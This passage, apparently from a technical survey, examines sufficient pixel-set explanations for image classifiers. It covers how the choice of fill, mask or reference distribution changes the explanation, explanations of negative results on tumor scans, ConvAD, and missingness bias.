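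Other replies make the role of correlation visible without removing it. Yu and colleagues remove one rule at a time, test whether the explanation still guarantees the label, and report the rules it needs alongside the explanation. For c = 0, they would report both "if c is 0, then a is 1" and "if c is 0, then b is 1", so a reader could see that the label depends on a and b. Watson and colleagues pair each sufficiency score with a necessity score, the share of samples with the outcome that have the property. With the three training images, A scores 1 for necessity, while B and C score 1/2, because the image 100 has output 1 without them.

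These replies are convincing if we want to know what we can infer about the label from the visible pixels, but less so if we want to know which pixels the classifier used. Interventional sufficiency is a better measure of the latter, because pasting breaks the correlation between the chosen pixels and the rest. Its drawback is that we must test B on the hybrids 010 and 110. If the classifier behaves erratically on unfamiliar images, pixels can fail this test even though they are sufficient in every image the classifier will be given.

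### When the distribution is unknown

The true distribution of photographs is unknown, but we can estimate interventional sufficiency from a sample alone. If we paste the pixels into 1,000 randomly chosen training images, the standard error of the estimate is at most 1.6 percentage points. Estimating conditional sufficiency, however, requires a model of which completions of a picture are plausible.

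In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study a simpler model, a detector that accepts images from the distribution and rejects all others. A pixel set is sufficient if the classifier returns the original label for every accepted image that matches the original on those pixels. They acknowledge that a perfect detector is unrealistic and treat the accepted images as an approximation of the distribution.

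If the detector accepts too many images, a sufficient set may be larger than necessary, but it still works on all real images. The set may fail on real images that the detector rejects. For example, with the three training images, a detector that accepted only 100 and 111 would make the empty set sufficient, even though the output for 000 is 0.

Even a safe error can change the explanation completely. Suppose the detector also accepts 110, which has output 0. Under conditioning, A and B are no longer sufficient, and the only explanation left is C, one of the two pixels that were explanations only because of correlation. Under pasting, A is no longer sufficient either, and the explanation grows to the whole image. A small error in the distribution makes only a small difference if we use probabilities and don't require certainty. If 110 has a probability of 1% and the other three images share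 the rest equally, A still has an interventional sufficiency of 0.99 and a conditional sufficiency of about 0.985.

Rules taken from data have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found that their rules held for about 99% of new rows on average, but with more than 2,000 rules per dataset, a typical new row would break roughly 20. A broken rule affects only the explanations that depend on it, which is another reason to report the rules each explanation uses.

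### The filler as a second black box

A detector or generative model good enough for photographs is likely to be a large neural network, so anyone who uses it to explain a classifier relies on a second system as opaque as the first. Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier on the images that a detector accepts is at least as hard as explaining the detector.

The proof uses pixel sets. Suppose we want a sufficient set for a detector-like function g at an image x. We choose a trivial classifier that gives x one label and every other image the opposite label, and build a detector that accepts exactly those images where g differs from g(x). A set is sufficient for the trivial classifier if no accepted image contains it, which means that g equals g(x) on every image containing the set. So any method for explaining even a trivial classifier within a distribution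 could also explain g.

The effect is largest for simple classifiers. The following table gives the difficulty of deciding whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists:

| Classifier | All inputs possible | Inputs accepted by a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
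| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The last row applies to image classifiers, which are mostly neural networks, and the detector doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class. Amir and colleagues also prove that a neural network can be combined with its detector into a single network. The combined network returns the original label whenever the detector rejects an image, as in Gorji and Rubin's construction. In principle, a verifier like the one in VeriX could then search for explanations directly. However, the combined network may be much larger than the classifier, and verifiers already have difficulty with small networks.

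The theorem is about computing time. A separate doubt, about what an explanation means, applies even to a perfect generative model. Suppose we keep a patch of a ladybug's wing case and the model draws the rest of the insect. The classifier returns "ladybug", but it may be responding to the head that the model drew. We then learn only that the patch was enough for the generative model and the classifier together. This is the same objection as the one about correlated pixels, except that the correlations are now stored in the generative model. An imperfect model adds its own mistakes. If it turned every curved red patch into a ladybug, such a patch would count as sufficient for "ladybug" even if many such patches in real photographs belonged to tomatoes.

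Every method fills the hidden pixels with something. A black mask amounts to a generative model that always predicts black, which is easy to understand but wrong about nearly every photograph. A learned model is harder to understand, but we can measure its accuracy on new images and inspect the images it generates. Probabilistic circuits remove one further source of error by giving exact answers about the distribution they have learned, though that distribution may still be inaccurate.

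Bassan and colleagues train networks to output a pixel set with each label, which offers a way to avoid the filler. Each training step runs the network twice, first on the original image and then on a version with the pixels outside the set replaced. The training penalises large sets and any change of label between the two runs. The replacement values can come from a generative model or be a fixed colour. With a fixed colour, the network sees partly covered pictures throughout its training, so they become familiar to it and a simple mask becomes a more reasonable test. Earlier methods covered parts of the training inputs at random, which left it unclear what to hide and how much, and risked hiding the features the network needed most. However, this approach explains a newly trained network, so it can't help explain a classifier that is already in use.

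## Explaining negative results and rare events

Weighting images by their probability causes a new problem when nearly all of them have the same label. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that labels brain scans "tumor" or "no tumor". Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumor during their lives, and far fewer have one on any given day. If K contains scans from the general population, the classifier labels almost all of them "no tumor".

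Take a healthy scan with this label and a single pixel X in it. In another person's scan, X has a different value and belongs to an explanation of "tumor". The healthy value of X then qualifies as a partial explanation of "no tumor", even with high thresholds:

- β can be high because pasting one healthy pixel into a random scan almost always gives "no tumor".
- α can be high because, in most healthy scans, changing X along with some other pixels would give "tumor". If the change doesn't work without X, then X is part of an actual cause of "no tumor".

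Chockler and Halpern agree that one pixel is not a good reason to believe that a brain has no tumor.

X is minimal even though the empty set reaches the same β. A smaller set counts only if it reaches both thresholds, and the empty set fails for any α above 0 because it contains no facts. The causal clause therefore rules out the empty set as an explanation but accepts almost any single pixel. The stricter conditions in Theorem 2 compare subsets by β alone, so under them the empty set would disqualify every other set and the scan would have no explanation.

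### Ten possible sites

An invented example shows how much an explanation can depend on the tumor rate. Suppose a patient has at most one brain tumor, which is equally likely to occur at any of ten sites. The classifier outputs "tumor" exactly when one of the sites contains a tumor. We want to explain the label "no tumor" for a scan in which all ten sites are clear.

If we paste k clear sites into a random scan, the label is "no tumor" unless the patient has a tumor at one of the other sites. With a tumor rate of p, the probability of "no tumor" is therefore

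1 − p(10 − k)/10.

| Clear sites pasted in | General population, p = 0.5% | Referred patients, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.9955 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.9985 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.9995 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a tumor at any site of the healthy scan changes the label, so each clear site is an actual cause of "no tumor", and any set of one or more sites reaches α = 1. In the general population, β = 0.99 is met without clearing any site, so each site is an explanation by itself and none is better than another. Among referred patients, β = 0.99 requires all ten sites. Lowering β to 0.9 reduces this to any seven of the ten, which gives 120 explanations.

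The result depends on the ratio (1 − β)/p, the share of all tumors that an explanation may leave uncovered. For referred patients with β = 0.9, the ratio is one third, so the explanation can omit three sites. In the general population with β = 0.99, the ratio is 2, so the explanation can omit every site.

Because β measures interventional sufficiency, it also counts scans in which the pasted tissue has covered a tumor. A doctor who has found seven sites clear would want to know how often such patients have no tumor at all. Among referred patients, this conditional probability is 0.70/0.79, or about 0.89. Eight sites must be clear for it to reach 0.9.

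### Changing the probabilities

Chockler and Halpern keep the definition, but they take the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumor and require α and β to be very close to 1. With these changes, they expect an explanation to include pixels from all the most likely tumor sites.

In the ten-site example, raising β has the same effect as changing the population. Even at a tumor rate of 0.5%, β = 0.9996 requires all ten sites. Raising α has no effect, since a single site already reaches 1. Using referred patients is more practical because the probabilities are easier to estimate. Distinguishing 0.9995 from 0.9996 would take roughly 200,000 random scans.

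To focus an explanation on the most suspicious regions, Chockler and Halpern also suggest making β "sufficiently small", which conflicts with requiring it to be close to 1. Suppose that 30% of referred patients have a tumor, but that two suspicious sites account for 12 percentage points each and the other eight for 0.75 each. The explanations then depend on β as follows:

- At 0.9, the only explanation is the two suspicious sites together.
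- At 0.85, one suspicious site with any four of the others also qualifies. This set is minimal but not the smallest, and Chockler and Halpern suggest adding code to select the smallest.
- At 0.8, either suspicious site is enough alone.
- At 0.7, any site is enough alone, including the least suspicious.

A lower β therefore works only within a narrow range, and finding that range requires knowing the tumor rate.

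Their alternative is to restrict K to images in which all the unsuspicious regions are white or another neutral colour. Clearing the two suspicious sites would then guarantee the label. White seems a poor choice, since they note that tumors look light on these scans. If a doctor decides which regions are suspicious, the classifier may also respond to others. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) describes a brain-scan network that treats eyeballs as signs of a tumor, a mistake that blanking out the eyes would hide.

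### A net of pixels

Chockler and Halpern propose a different kind of explanation for when the smallest possible size of a tumor is known. It covers the scan with a "net" of pixels that cannot belong to a tumor, spaced too closely for a tumor to fit between them.

For example, suppose a scan has 256 by 256 pixels and the classifier outputs "tumor" only if it finds a solid light square at least 16 pixels wide. A grid of dark pixels, placed where every sixteenth row crosses every sixteenth column, puts at least one dark pixel in every such square. The grid has 256 pixels, about 0.4% of the image. Pasting it into any image guarantees "no tumor", so β is 1 for every K and the tumor rate no longer matters. The grid is also minimal, because each square 16 pixels wide contains exactly one of its pixels, and removing that pixel leaves room for a light square.

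However, a net carries little information about the particular scan. On a completely dark scan, moving the whole grid by one pixel gives another net that works just as well. Single pixels also may not be enough, because a real network might recognise a tumor with one dark pixel in it. Chockler and Halpern's published version describes small dark grey patches instead. They add that this approach wouldn't explain why a picture has no cat in it, because cats come in many colours.

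Chockler and Halpern refer in one place to the smallest tumor and in another to the smallest tumor that the model recognises. These two sizes can differ. *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* reports that models trained to detect the spread of breast cancer may overlook small tumors. A net based on the smallest tumor such a model recognises would correctly explain its negative result, but a smaller tumor could fit through the gaps.

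### How a radiologist explains a clear scan

Chockler and Halpern compare their approach with a radiologist explaining a clear scan to a colleague. The radiologist points out the most suspicious regions and explains why the features there do not indicate a tumor. In their account, the sufficiency clause corresponds to the remark that certain pixels could not be part of a tumor, and the causal clause to the remark that certain pixels would have to be different. They conclude that this is "exactly" what partial explanation provides.

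The comparison works for the choice of regions but less well for the reasons. A radiologist might explain that a bright spot is a blood vessel, but a pixel set gives only positions and values. *Why Is There a Tumor?* tries to provide reasons for positive results, using models that give clinical reasons for their findings and point to the visual evidence.

A radiologist also names what is absent. *Explanations based on the Missing (2018)* calls such facts "pertinent negatives". For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. In the pixel-value encoding, a dark pixel is a fact like any other, so Halpern's definition applies to absence without special treatment, but someone looking at a set of dark pixels still has to know what they rule out.

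### Is it legitimate to change K?

Chockler and Halpern change the probabilities because the original ones make a single pixel look like a good explanation. This invites the objection that anyone can get the answer they want by choosing K. The ten-site example supports the objection. With β = 0.9, the number of sites that must be clear depends on the tumor rate:

| Tumor rate among the scans in K | Clear sites needed to reach β = 0.9 |
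|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 30% | 7 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 100% | 9 |

Two hospitals that refer different patients would get different explanations of the same classifier's output for the same scan, although the classifier computes that output in the same way. Chockler and Halpern are also inconsistent about K. They call it "crucial" that K contain all images in their example of the cat with a small head, but here they count the freedom to restrict K as an advantage.

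People always ask for an explanation against some background. If someone asks why a healthy passer-by has no brain tumor, a reasonable answer is that tumors are rare. A doctor who has referred a patient because of worrying symptoms already knows this and wants to know what in the scan rules a tumor out. The classifier will also be used on scans of referred patients, which is a reason to choose such scans as reference images regardless of the explanation they produce.

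This defence is convincing if we choose K from the way the hospital uses the classifier, before looking at any explanations, and report it with the result. It is weaker if we adjust K until the pixels look sensible. We can also remove the dependence on the tumor rate by limiting the share of tumors that an explanation may leave uncovered. With a limit of 10%, the ten-site example requires nine clear sites at every hospital. This is equivalent to testing on tumor scans alone with β = 0.9, except that EX3 requires K to include at least one scan labelled "no tumor", though that scan can have negligible probability. The explanation then addresses why the label is "no tumor" rather than "tumor", and it still depends on how likely a tumor is at each site.

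Domain knowledge needs more care because it can be a good guide to which pictures a classifier will receive without showing which parts of a picture it uses. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare, notes that explainability tools explain the model and not the world. In an earlier version of their paper, Chockler and Halpern suggest that we can ignore the sea when explaining the absence of cats from a seascape, because cats are not marine animals. This helps explain why the scene contains no cat, but a classifier might still output "cat" if someone pasted one onto the waves.

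### Why ranking pixels doesn't work well

Most tools for finding small pixel sets first rank the pixels and then add them in order. Chockler and Halpern argue that there is no obvious way to rank pixels when explaining an absence, because a tumor can appear anywhere in the brain, so all pixels are equally important. This is overstated, since their own remedies treat some regions as more suspicious than others. A better explanation for the lack of an obvious ranking is that these tools test a scan by covering parts of it, which can hide a tumor but not add one.

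In the ten-site example, suppose covering a site makes it look clear. The classifier then labels the healthy scan "no tumor" whichever sites are covered, even if all ten are. ReX would find that no rectangle matters more than another and would stop after the first split. The single-context explanation would be the empty set.

Even for positive results, explanations can be poor when too few of the partly covered images change label. When Blake and colleagues ran RISE on brain scans labelled "tumor", 77% of the partly covered images kept the label, because each covering hid only about 10% of the scan. The resulting maps highlighted too much, often at the front of the head. For a healthy scan, the share of images that keep their label could be close to 100%.

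In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis (2023)*, two heat-map methods highlighted the corners or borders of scans where the model found no nodule. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model was not focusing on anything inside the image. Even if that is right, the heat maps do not identify the tissue that ruled out a nodule.

Heat maps are sometimes more informative about negative results. A presentation published by the National Academies describes an audit of models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The maps showed that clear areas at the base of the lungs counted towards a negative result, which makes medical sense. But some negative results relied on a medically meaningless cue, the markers that label the left and right sides of the X-ray.

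Some methods can directly detect when a network relies on the absence of a feature. *What is Missing? (2026)* trained a small network in which one output responded to the absence of a green pixel. An existing counterfactual method identified the pixel as important but could not show whether its presence or its absence mattered. A modified attribution method and a search for inputs that minimise the output showed that the output depended on the pixel's absence. This toy example confirms that a network can learn to use absence as evidence.

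### Results on medical images

Blake and colleagues compared five tools on brain scans from 110 patients. The 3,929 images were slices, and a radiologist had outlined the tumors. They discarded all the slices without a tumor because there was "no clear definition" of an explanation for a negative result. Of the remaining 1,370, they also excluded 118 in which the network had missed the tumor. They then measured how well each tool's pixel set matched the radiologist's outline, using the Dice coefficient:

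| Tool | Average Dice coefficient | Average number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

*Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* reports the same Dice scores for ReX and Grad-CAM and calls their performance "comparable". Their scores vary widely between slices, with standard deviations of about 0.2. All the tools ran with default settings apart from the number of altered images, so tuning might change the ranking. Blake and colleagues presented the comparison at a workshop in October 2025, but the first version dates from 2023.

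As with the outlined photographs, a low Dice score can be due to the network rather than the tool. CHAI shows a scan that the network correctly labels as cancerous, but ReX highlights an eyeball instead of the tumor. Developers often remove eyes and skulls from scans before training to stop networks from relying on them.

Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended ReX to whole three-dimensional scans in *3D ReX*. They trained a network on scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, and it reached 97% accuracy on 124 test scans. When they replaced hidden regions with zeros, the explanations lay close to the damaged tissue. When they used tissue from a healthy scan instead, the explanations highlighted other parts of the brain, and when they used the average brightness, the explanations were not interpretable. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the network may use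 a complex set of regions. The scans of stroke patients and healthy people came from different collections, so another possibility is that the network partly learned to recognise the collection. The paper does not include a large-scale evaluation, so it is too early to choose between these interpretations.

Two more recent tools deal with negative results. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) present the first, nito, in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*. Nito builds on the causal definition of explanation. It computes a template in advance from the model and a dataset, then projects the template onto each new scan. It therefore doesn't have to rank the pixels of a healthy scan, and it needs no access to the model's internals. They tried nito on several collections of medical images with solid tumors. As with the net, most of the explanation is fixed before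 anyone looks at the patient's scan.

The other tool is the counterfactual method that Kelly and colleagues published in 2026, which alters a healthy scan until its label changes. They chose this approach because they consider explanations based on masking "less insightful" for negative results. Given a scan labelled "no tumor", their program works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan labelled "tumor" in a reference collection.
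2. Take the pixel values from that scan's causal explanation, which ReX has computed in advance.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of the explanation in the other scan.
4. Move the pixels inside the rectangle step by step towards those values until the label changes. If it does not change, try a larger rectangle.

The success rates given earlier for brain scans and skin images are based on different limits on visual difference. On one of the two measures, the limit was 0.25 for brain scans and 0.48 for skin images, so the method did worse on skin images despite the looser limit.

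Kelly and colleagues also tested two generative models. One changed the label of most brain scans, but only by altering them drastically. Measured by pixel values, the difference between each altered scan and its original was larger than the difference between the two scans in 99% of pairs from the collection. On skin images, both generative models succeeded more often than the causal method when larger changes were allowed.

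The tests included scans with tumors the network had missed, since a doctor using the method would not know which negative results were wrong. For such a scan, the method can show how small a change would have led the network to report a tumor. The altered scan does not have to look like real disease, because the aim is to examine the network's decision.

In the ten-site example, a counterfactual would add a tumor at one site. This shows that the site being clear is an actual cause of "no tumor", which is what α concerns, but not which sites must be clear to make the label likely. The latter is what β concerns and what a net of pixels is meant to show.

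## Experiments that change what fills the hidden pixels

For the three-pixel classifier, changing the background can produce an entirely different explanation. This would matter less if ordinary photographs gave nearly the same pixel set whatever filled the hidden pixels. Chanchal and colleagues tested this by running the same searches with four masking values: zero, the average, and the minimum and maximum pixel values. They used three convolutional networks and 150 photographs each from ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 (a newer set of test images) and PASCAL-VOC.

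The masking value can change the size of the sets considerably. These are the average sizes for ReX on ImageNet when a set has to keep at least 90% of the original confidence:

| What hides the other pixels | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.0% | 17.4% | 6.3% |
| Average | 13.0% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Minimum | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| Maximum | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
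| ConvAD (no masking value) | 23.8% | 26.7% | 15.9% |

For ResNet-50, the maximum value gives sets twice as large as zero does. For EfficientNet-V2, the four values hardly differ.

The masking value also changes where the sets lie. Chanchal and colleagues report average Dice coefficients between 0.56 and 0.78 for sets found with different masking values, although the tables in their appendix range from 0.31 to 0.82. Grad-CAM has the highest figures. It ranks pixels without masking any of them, so the masking value affects only how far down the ranking the search has to go. ReX also uses the masking value to build the ranking, and its averages are lower, at 0.50 to 0.65 on ImageNet and 0.31 to 0.39 on PASCAL-VOC. Two sets that ReX finds for the same PASCAL-VOC photograph with different masking values typically share about a third of their pixels.

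This overlap may be low only because a new masking value changes which of a photograph's sufficient sets ReX ranks first, so each set could still work with other masking values. Whether or not it does, the set that a user sees depends on the masking value, which most users never look at.

### Switching off activations instead of painting over pixels

Chanchal and colleagues want to avoid masking values altogether. Their method, ConvAD, leaves the picture unchanged and switches off the parts of the network that respond to the hidden pixels. A convolutional network computes each of its internal values, or activations, from a small window of values in the layer before. ConvAD passes a map of the visible pixels through the network alongside the picture:

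1. After each convolution, work out what share of each activation's window is visible.
2. If the share is no higher than a threshold τ, mark the activation as hidden.
3. Set the hidden activations to zero before the next convolution, and also before and after any step that changes the size of the grid.
4. Use the updated map for the next layer.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original when nothing is hidden. LayerMask, an older method with the same aim, has no such guarantee, and its output can differ from the original network's even when nothing is hidden.

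ConvAD's designers acknowledge three limitations. The method works only for convolutional networks, it needs access to the network's internals, and information leaks in at the edges of the hidden region, where a window can contain both visible and hidden pixels. In the published pseudocode, the first layer processes the whole picture before anything is switched off, so the output for such a window is computed from the real values of its hidden pixels. The first layer of ResNet-50 has windows 7 pixels wide. One visible pixel keeps every window that contains it active, and together these windows can cover 13 by 13 pixels.

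A higher τ would reduce the leakage but also switch off activations that respond to visible pixels. All the experiments use τ = 0. Chanchal and colleagues call this the strictest setting, but by their definition it switches off the fewest activations and allows the most leakage.

ConvAD also fills the hidden region with a value, zero. A network trained on complete photographs has rarely processed a layer in which four fifths of the activations are zero. The three-pixel classifier shows why it is hard to avoid choosing a fill value. Its output depends on whether B equals C, and if both are switched off, the picture no longer determines whether they match. The network must still produce an output, and with ConvAD it does so using zeros.

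The sets found with ConvAD overlap less with the others. Chanchal and colleagues give maximum Dice coefficients between 0.2 and 0.47 (0.05 to 0.69 in the appendix), and conclude that ConvAD finds different sets, not just larger ones. For ReX on ImageNet, the difference is clearest for RegNetY, where the average coefficient is 0.23. The difference in average size alone would still allow a coefficient of roughly 0.6 if every set found by masking lay inside the ConvAD set. For ResNet-50, however, the average is 0.44, close to the 0.50 between sets found with different masking values, so switching to ConvAD changes the sets only slightly more than changing the masking colour does.

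In one photograph of an ibex, the network labelled all five pixel sets "ibex", but only the ConvAD set included any part of the animal. Chanchal and colleagues present such examples as a sign of quality. They also write that an explanation doesn't have to seem plausible to people if the goal is to uncover how a model decides. By that standard, the example is weak evidence of quality, because the network may have learned to recognise the ibex by its surroundings.

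### Pasting the sets onto other backgrounds

A better test is to paste each pixel set onto backgrounds that were not used in the search and check whether the network still returns the original label. Chanchal and colleagues did this with 100 plain colours and recorded the share of them on which the label stayed the same. This share is β, the sufficiency half of Halpern's partial explanation, with the 100 backgrounds as K. They repeated the test with 100 photographs of other classes.

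On plain colours, the ConvAD sets usually had the highest β, and none of the four masking values was consistently better than the others. Some of ConvAD's advantage may come from size, since a larger set leaves less of the background visible. The advantage was most prominent for EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY. On ImageNet, ConvAD's sets for these networks are also about 44% and 57% larger than those from the masking value with the largest sets, compared with 9% for ResNet-50.

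Chanchal and colleagues recognise the same problem in a competing method. When they tested whether a set found for one network also works for another, a variant of LayerMask did very well, but they discounted the result because its sets were so large. ConvAD's own sets transferred up to 22% better than the others, and it seems fair to discount that result too, though by less. Enlarging the other sets to match ConvAD's before comparing them would show how much of the advantage is due to size.

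Plain colours are also a lenient test, because they cannot reveal that the output depends on two hidden pixels matching. The three-pixel classifier has two plain backgrounds, 000 and 111, and B equals C in both. Pasting A = 1 onto either gives the output 1, so β is 1 on plain backgrounds, but it is 0.5 over all eight images.

β was much lower when the pixels were pasted onto other photographs, at about 0.2 even for ConvAD sets that kept 90% of the original confidence. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a photograph already has a clear label, which the pasted pixels must overturn, whereas on a plain colour they only have to break a near-tie between labels.

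A score of 0.2 is difficult to judge. If we paste part of an ibex onto a photograph of a bus, most of the bus is still visible, so "bus" is a reasonable answer. A set with no influence would score close to 0, since none of the backgrounds belongs to the original class. The pasted pixels therefore clearly influence the classifier, but usually not enough to override the object already in the photograph. Whether that disqualifies them as an explanation depends on whether the questioner cares about pictures with two objects.

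### One pixel set, three tests

Bassan and colleagues made the comparison in a different way, by testing the same pixel sets with three kinds of filling. The comparison comes from their work on networks that output a pixel set with each label, an approach they call sufficient subset training. The extra output gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the pixels that score at least 0.5 form the set. Training minimises the sum

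prediction error + λ × (error after refilling the other pixels) + ξ × (size of the set).

Bassan and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and adjusted only ξ, which controls the trade-off between small sets and reliable ones.

They compared these networks with three tools that explain an ordinary network after training: Anchors, the deletion method from *What made you do this?* (which finds what its designers call sufficient input subsets), and gradient search, which adjusts a mask step by step using the network's gradients. The table shows how often the sets kept the label on handwritten digits:

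| Method | Average size | Small perturbations | Random filling | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |
| Trained with small perturbations | 1.4% | 99.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Trained with random filling | 0.65% | not reported | 99.1% | not reported |
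| Trained with a black background | 23.7% | not reported | not reported | 96.5% |

The Anchors sets score very well in one column but poorly on the black-background test. The classifier gives even an all-black picture some label, so if the ten digits were equally common, a set with no influence on the label would still pass this test about one time in ten. The Anchors sets pass only slightly more often.

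The small-perturbation test is easy to pass because it hides very little. Each pixel outside the set can change by at most 0.12. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a white stroke stays at 0.88 or above and the black around it at 0.12 or below, so the digit stays legible. The network can still get the label from the pixels that are supposed to be hidden. Even the empty set would pass if no change of this size could alter the network's label.

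The scores in that column fit this explanation. The three tools' pixel sets cover from 2.4% to 40.4% of the picture, yet their pass rates differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. If the chosen pixels were responsible for the passes, a seventeenfold difference in size should have changed the rates more.

The test is also weaker than VeriX's guarantee for changes of limited size. Bassan and colleagues run an attack that searches for a change that would alter the label, and a set passes if the attack fails. VeriX needed about 23% of a digit's pixels to rule out such changes at a size of 5%, whereas sets a tenth as large nearly always pass this test at 12%. The networks are different, and VeriX's sets are not the smallest possible, but the gap suggests that the attack misses some of these changes.

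Random filling gives every hidden pixel an independent random value. This is a more serious test because it removes the rest of the digit, but the resulting noise looks nothing like another digit. Black filling can produce another digit, because black means no stroke in these images, so hiding part of an 8 can turn it into a 3. Bassan and colleagues chose black as an intuitive filling because the images' borders are already black. That is a good reason to regard black as realistic, but not as neutral. They suggest a different reason for the large sets in the last row, which is that a fixed filling pushes the network further from its training data than random values do.

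Sufficient input subsets do better with black, but still succeed only 46% of the time. Each set passed a test when the search found it, presumably with a different filling, so the 46% probably measures how often a set that is sufficient with one filling remains sufficient with another.

Each row for the specially trained networks describes a different network, scored only with the filling it trained with, so the table doesn't show whether a network trained with noise would also work with black. A set of 0.65% contains about five pixels. Those five may really identify the digit, or the network may have learned to encode its answer in the positions of the pixels it keeps, which is possible because it both chooses the pixels and classifies the refilled picture. Testing a separately trained network on the same five pixels would help distinguish these explanations.

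On larger pictures, the method was less reliable than Anchors but faster, and it selected fewer pixels. On ImageNet, it selected 0.46% of the pixels almost instantly, and its selections passed the small-perturbation test 80.9% of the time. Anchors selected 20.3%, took about two minutes per picture and passed 88.9% of the time. The training also lowered the network's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

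### From "these pixels suffice" to "the classifier relies on them"

People usually compute a sufficient pixel set to learn which parts of an image the classifier uses. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) concluded from such sets that a network can find strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture where people see nothing relevant, a problem they called overinterpretation. For a photograph labelled "pizza", the set lay mainly on the plate and the table. For photographs labelled "traffic light" and "street sign", the sets consisted of sky pixels.

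"Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies" uses the sufficient input subsets method and fills hidden pixels with the average colour. The original method would need about 4 billion runs of the network for a single ImageNet photograph, so the paper introduces a faster version that uses gradients to choose 100 pixels to hide at a time. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the picture to reach 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, three networks needed between 2.2% and 2.5% of the picture, or about 25 pixels, to reach 99% confidence.

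Carter and colleagues kept only the best 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture. The networks labelled these fragments almost as accurately as the full pictures, and with slightly higher confidence on average. Four people labelled a sample of 100 such fragments and got 19% right. They got 40% right when 30% of the pixels were visible, and 68% when half were.

The locations of the pixels are less reliable evidence than their number. On ImageNet, the sets clustered at the borders of photographs, which Carter and colleagues took to mean that the network depends heavily on backgrounds. But when they ran both versions of their method on CIFAR-10, the gradient version produced sets concentrated at the edges and the original version generally did not. The original version did favour the bottom border in one network, but mostly because of how it broke ties between equally useful pixels. With random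 tie-breaking, the sets moved towards the centre. Only the gradient version was fast enough for ImageNet, so the search itself may have caused some of the clustering there.

Carter and colleagues point out that all the sets are still sufficient, because they checked each one by running the network. But sufficiency with one masking value is little evidence of which pixels the network relies on. With a black mask, A alone is sufficient for 111, but it would be wrong to conclude that the three-pixel classifier looks only at A. Kelly and colleagues do not claim that a minimal set is the only information a network uses.

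### The objection that masked pictures are unfamiliar

A picture with 95% of its pixels covered is unlike anything in the training data. The usual objection is that we then can't tell whether the label changed because information was removed or because the picture looks strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this version of the objection too weak, because for a particular trained network we know that replacing some inputs caused the output to change.

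Their own objection is that people expect the explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, but the network has learned nothing about inputs unlike that data. Its output on such inputs depends largely on accidents of training, such as the random starting values. They give the example of a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, a tool replaces the word with a special token for a missing word. That token never appeared in the training data for the task, so the data didn't determine how the model should respond to it.

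As a remedy, Hase and colleagues trained language models with a second copy of each text that had most of its words hidden at random but kept the correct label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with hidden words. In one collection of texts, it also made small sufficient sets harder to find. A simple random search found sets of words that kept all the original confidence in ordinary models, but the best sets it found in the models trained on hidden words lost about 15 percentage points. Sufficiency scores changed little in the other collections, but a companion measure, the loss of confidence when the chosen words are removed, fell in all of them. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make such scores easier to improve, because a search can more easily find a combination that pushes the confidence to an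 extreme.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how masking itself changes the label of a photograph in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50. As more patches disappeared, even unimportant ones, the network increasingly labelled the images "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new labels had little to do with the original.

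This effect, called missingness bias, can make an explanation worthless. When LIME explanations for ResNet-50 were produced with eight different masking colours, they agreed on the most important patches barely more than random explanations did. The usual check, hiding the top-ranked patches and measuring how quickly the label changes, didn't help either, because ResNet-50's label changed about as quickly for a random ranking as for LIME's.

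The same bias affects sufficient sets. A set of ladybug pixels on a black background has to outweigh the black area's effect on the classifier, so the set's size partly depends on how strong that effect is. If the picture actually shows a maze, the black area may provide much of the evidence for that class, and the set could be misleadingly small.

Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the bias. The first used a vision transformer, which treats each patch of the picture as a separate token, so hidden patches can be left out instead of painted over. With patches left out this way, a small transformer mostly kept its original label or moved to a related one. Its LIME explanations also agree perfectly across masking colours, but only because this method uses no colour. The second was to retrain ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out. The retrained model's LIME explanation did better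 than a random one in the same check.

### Training on the chosen pixels alone

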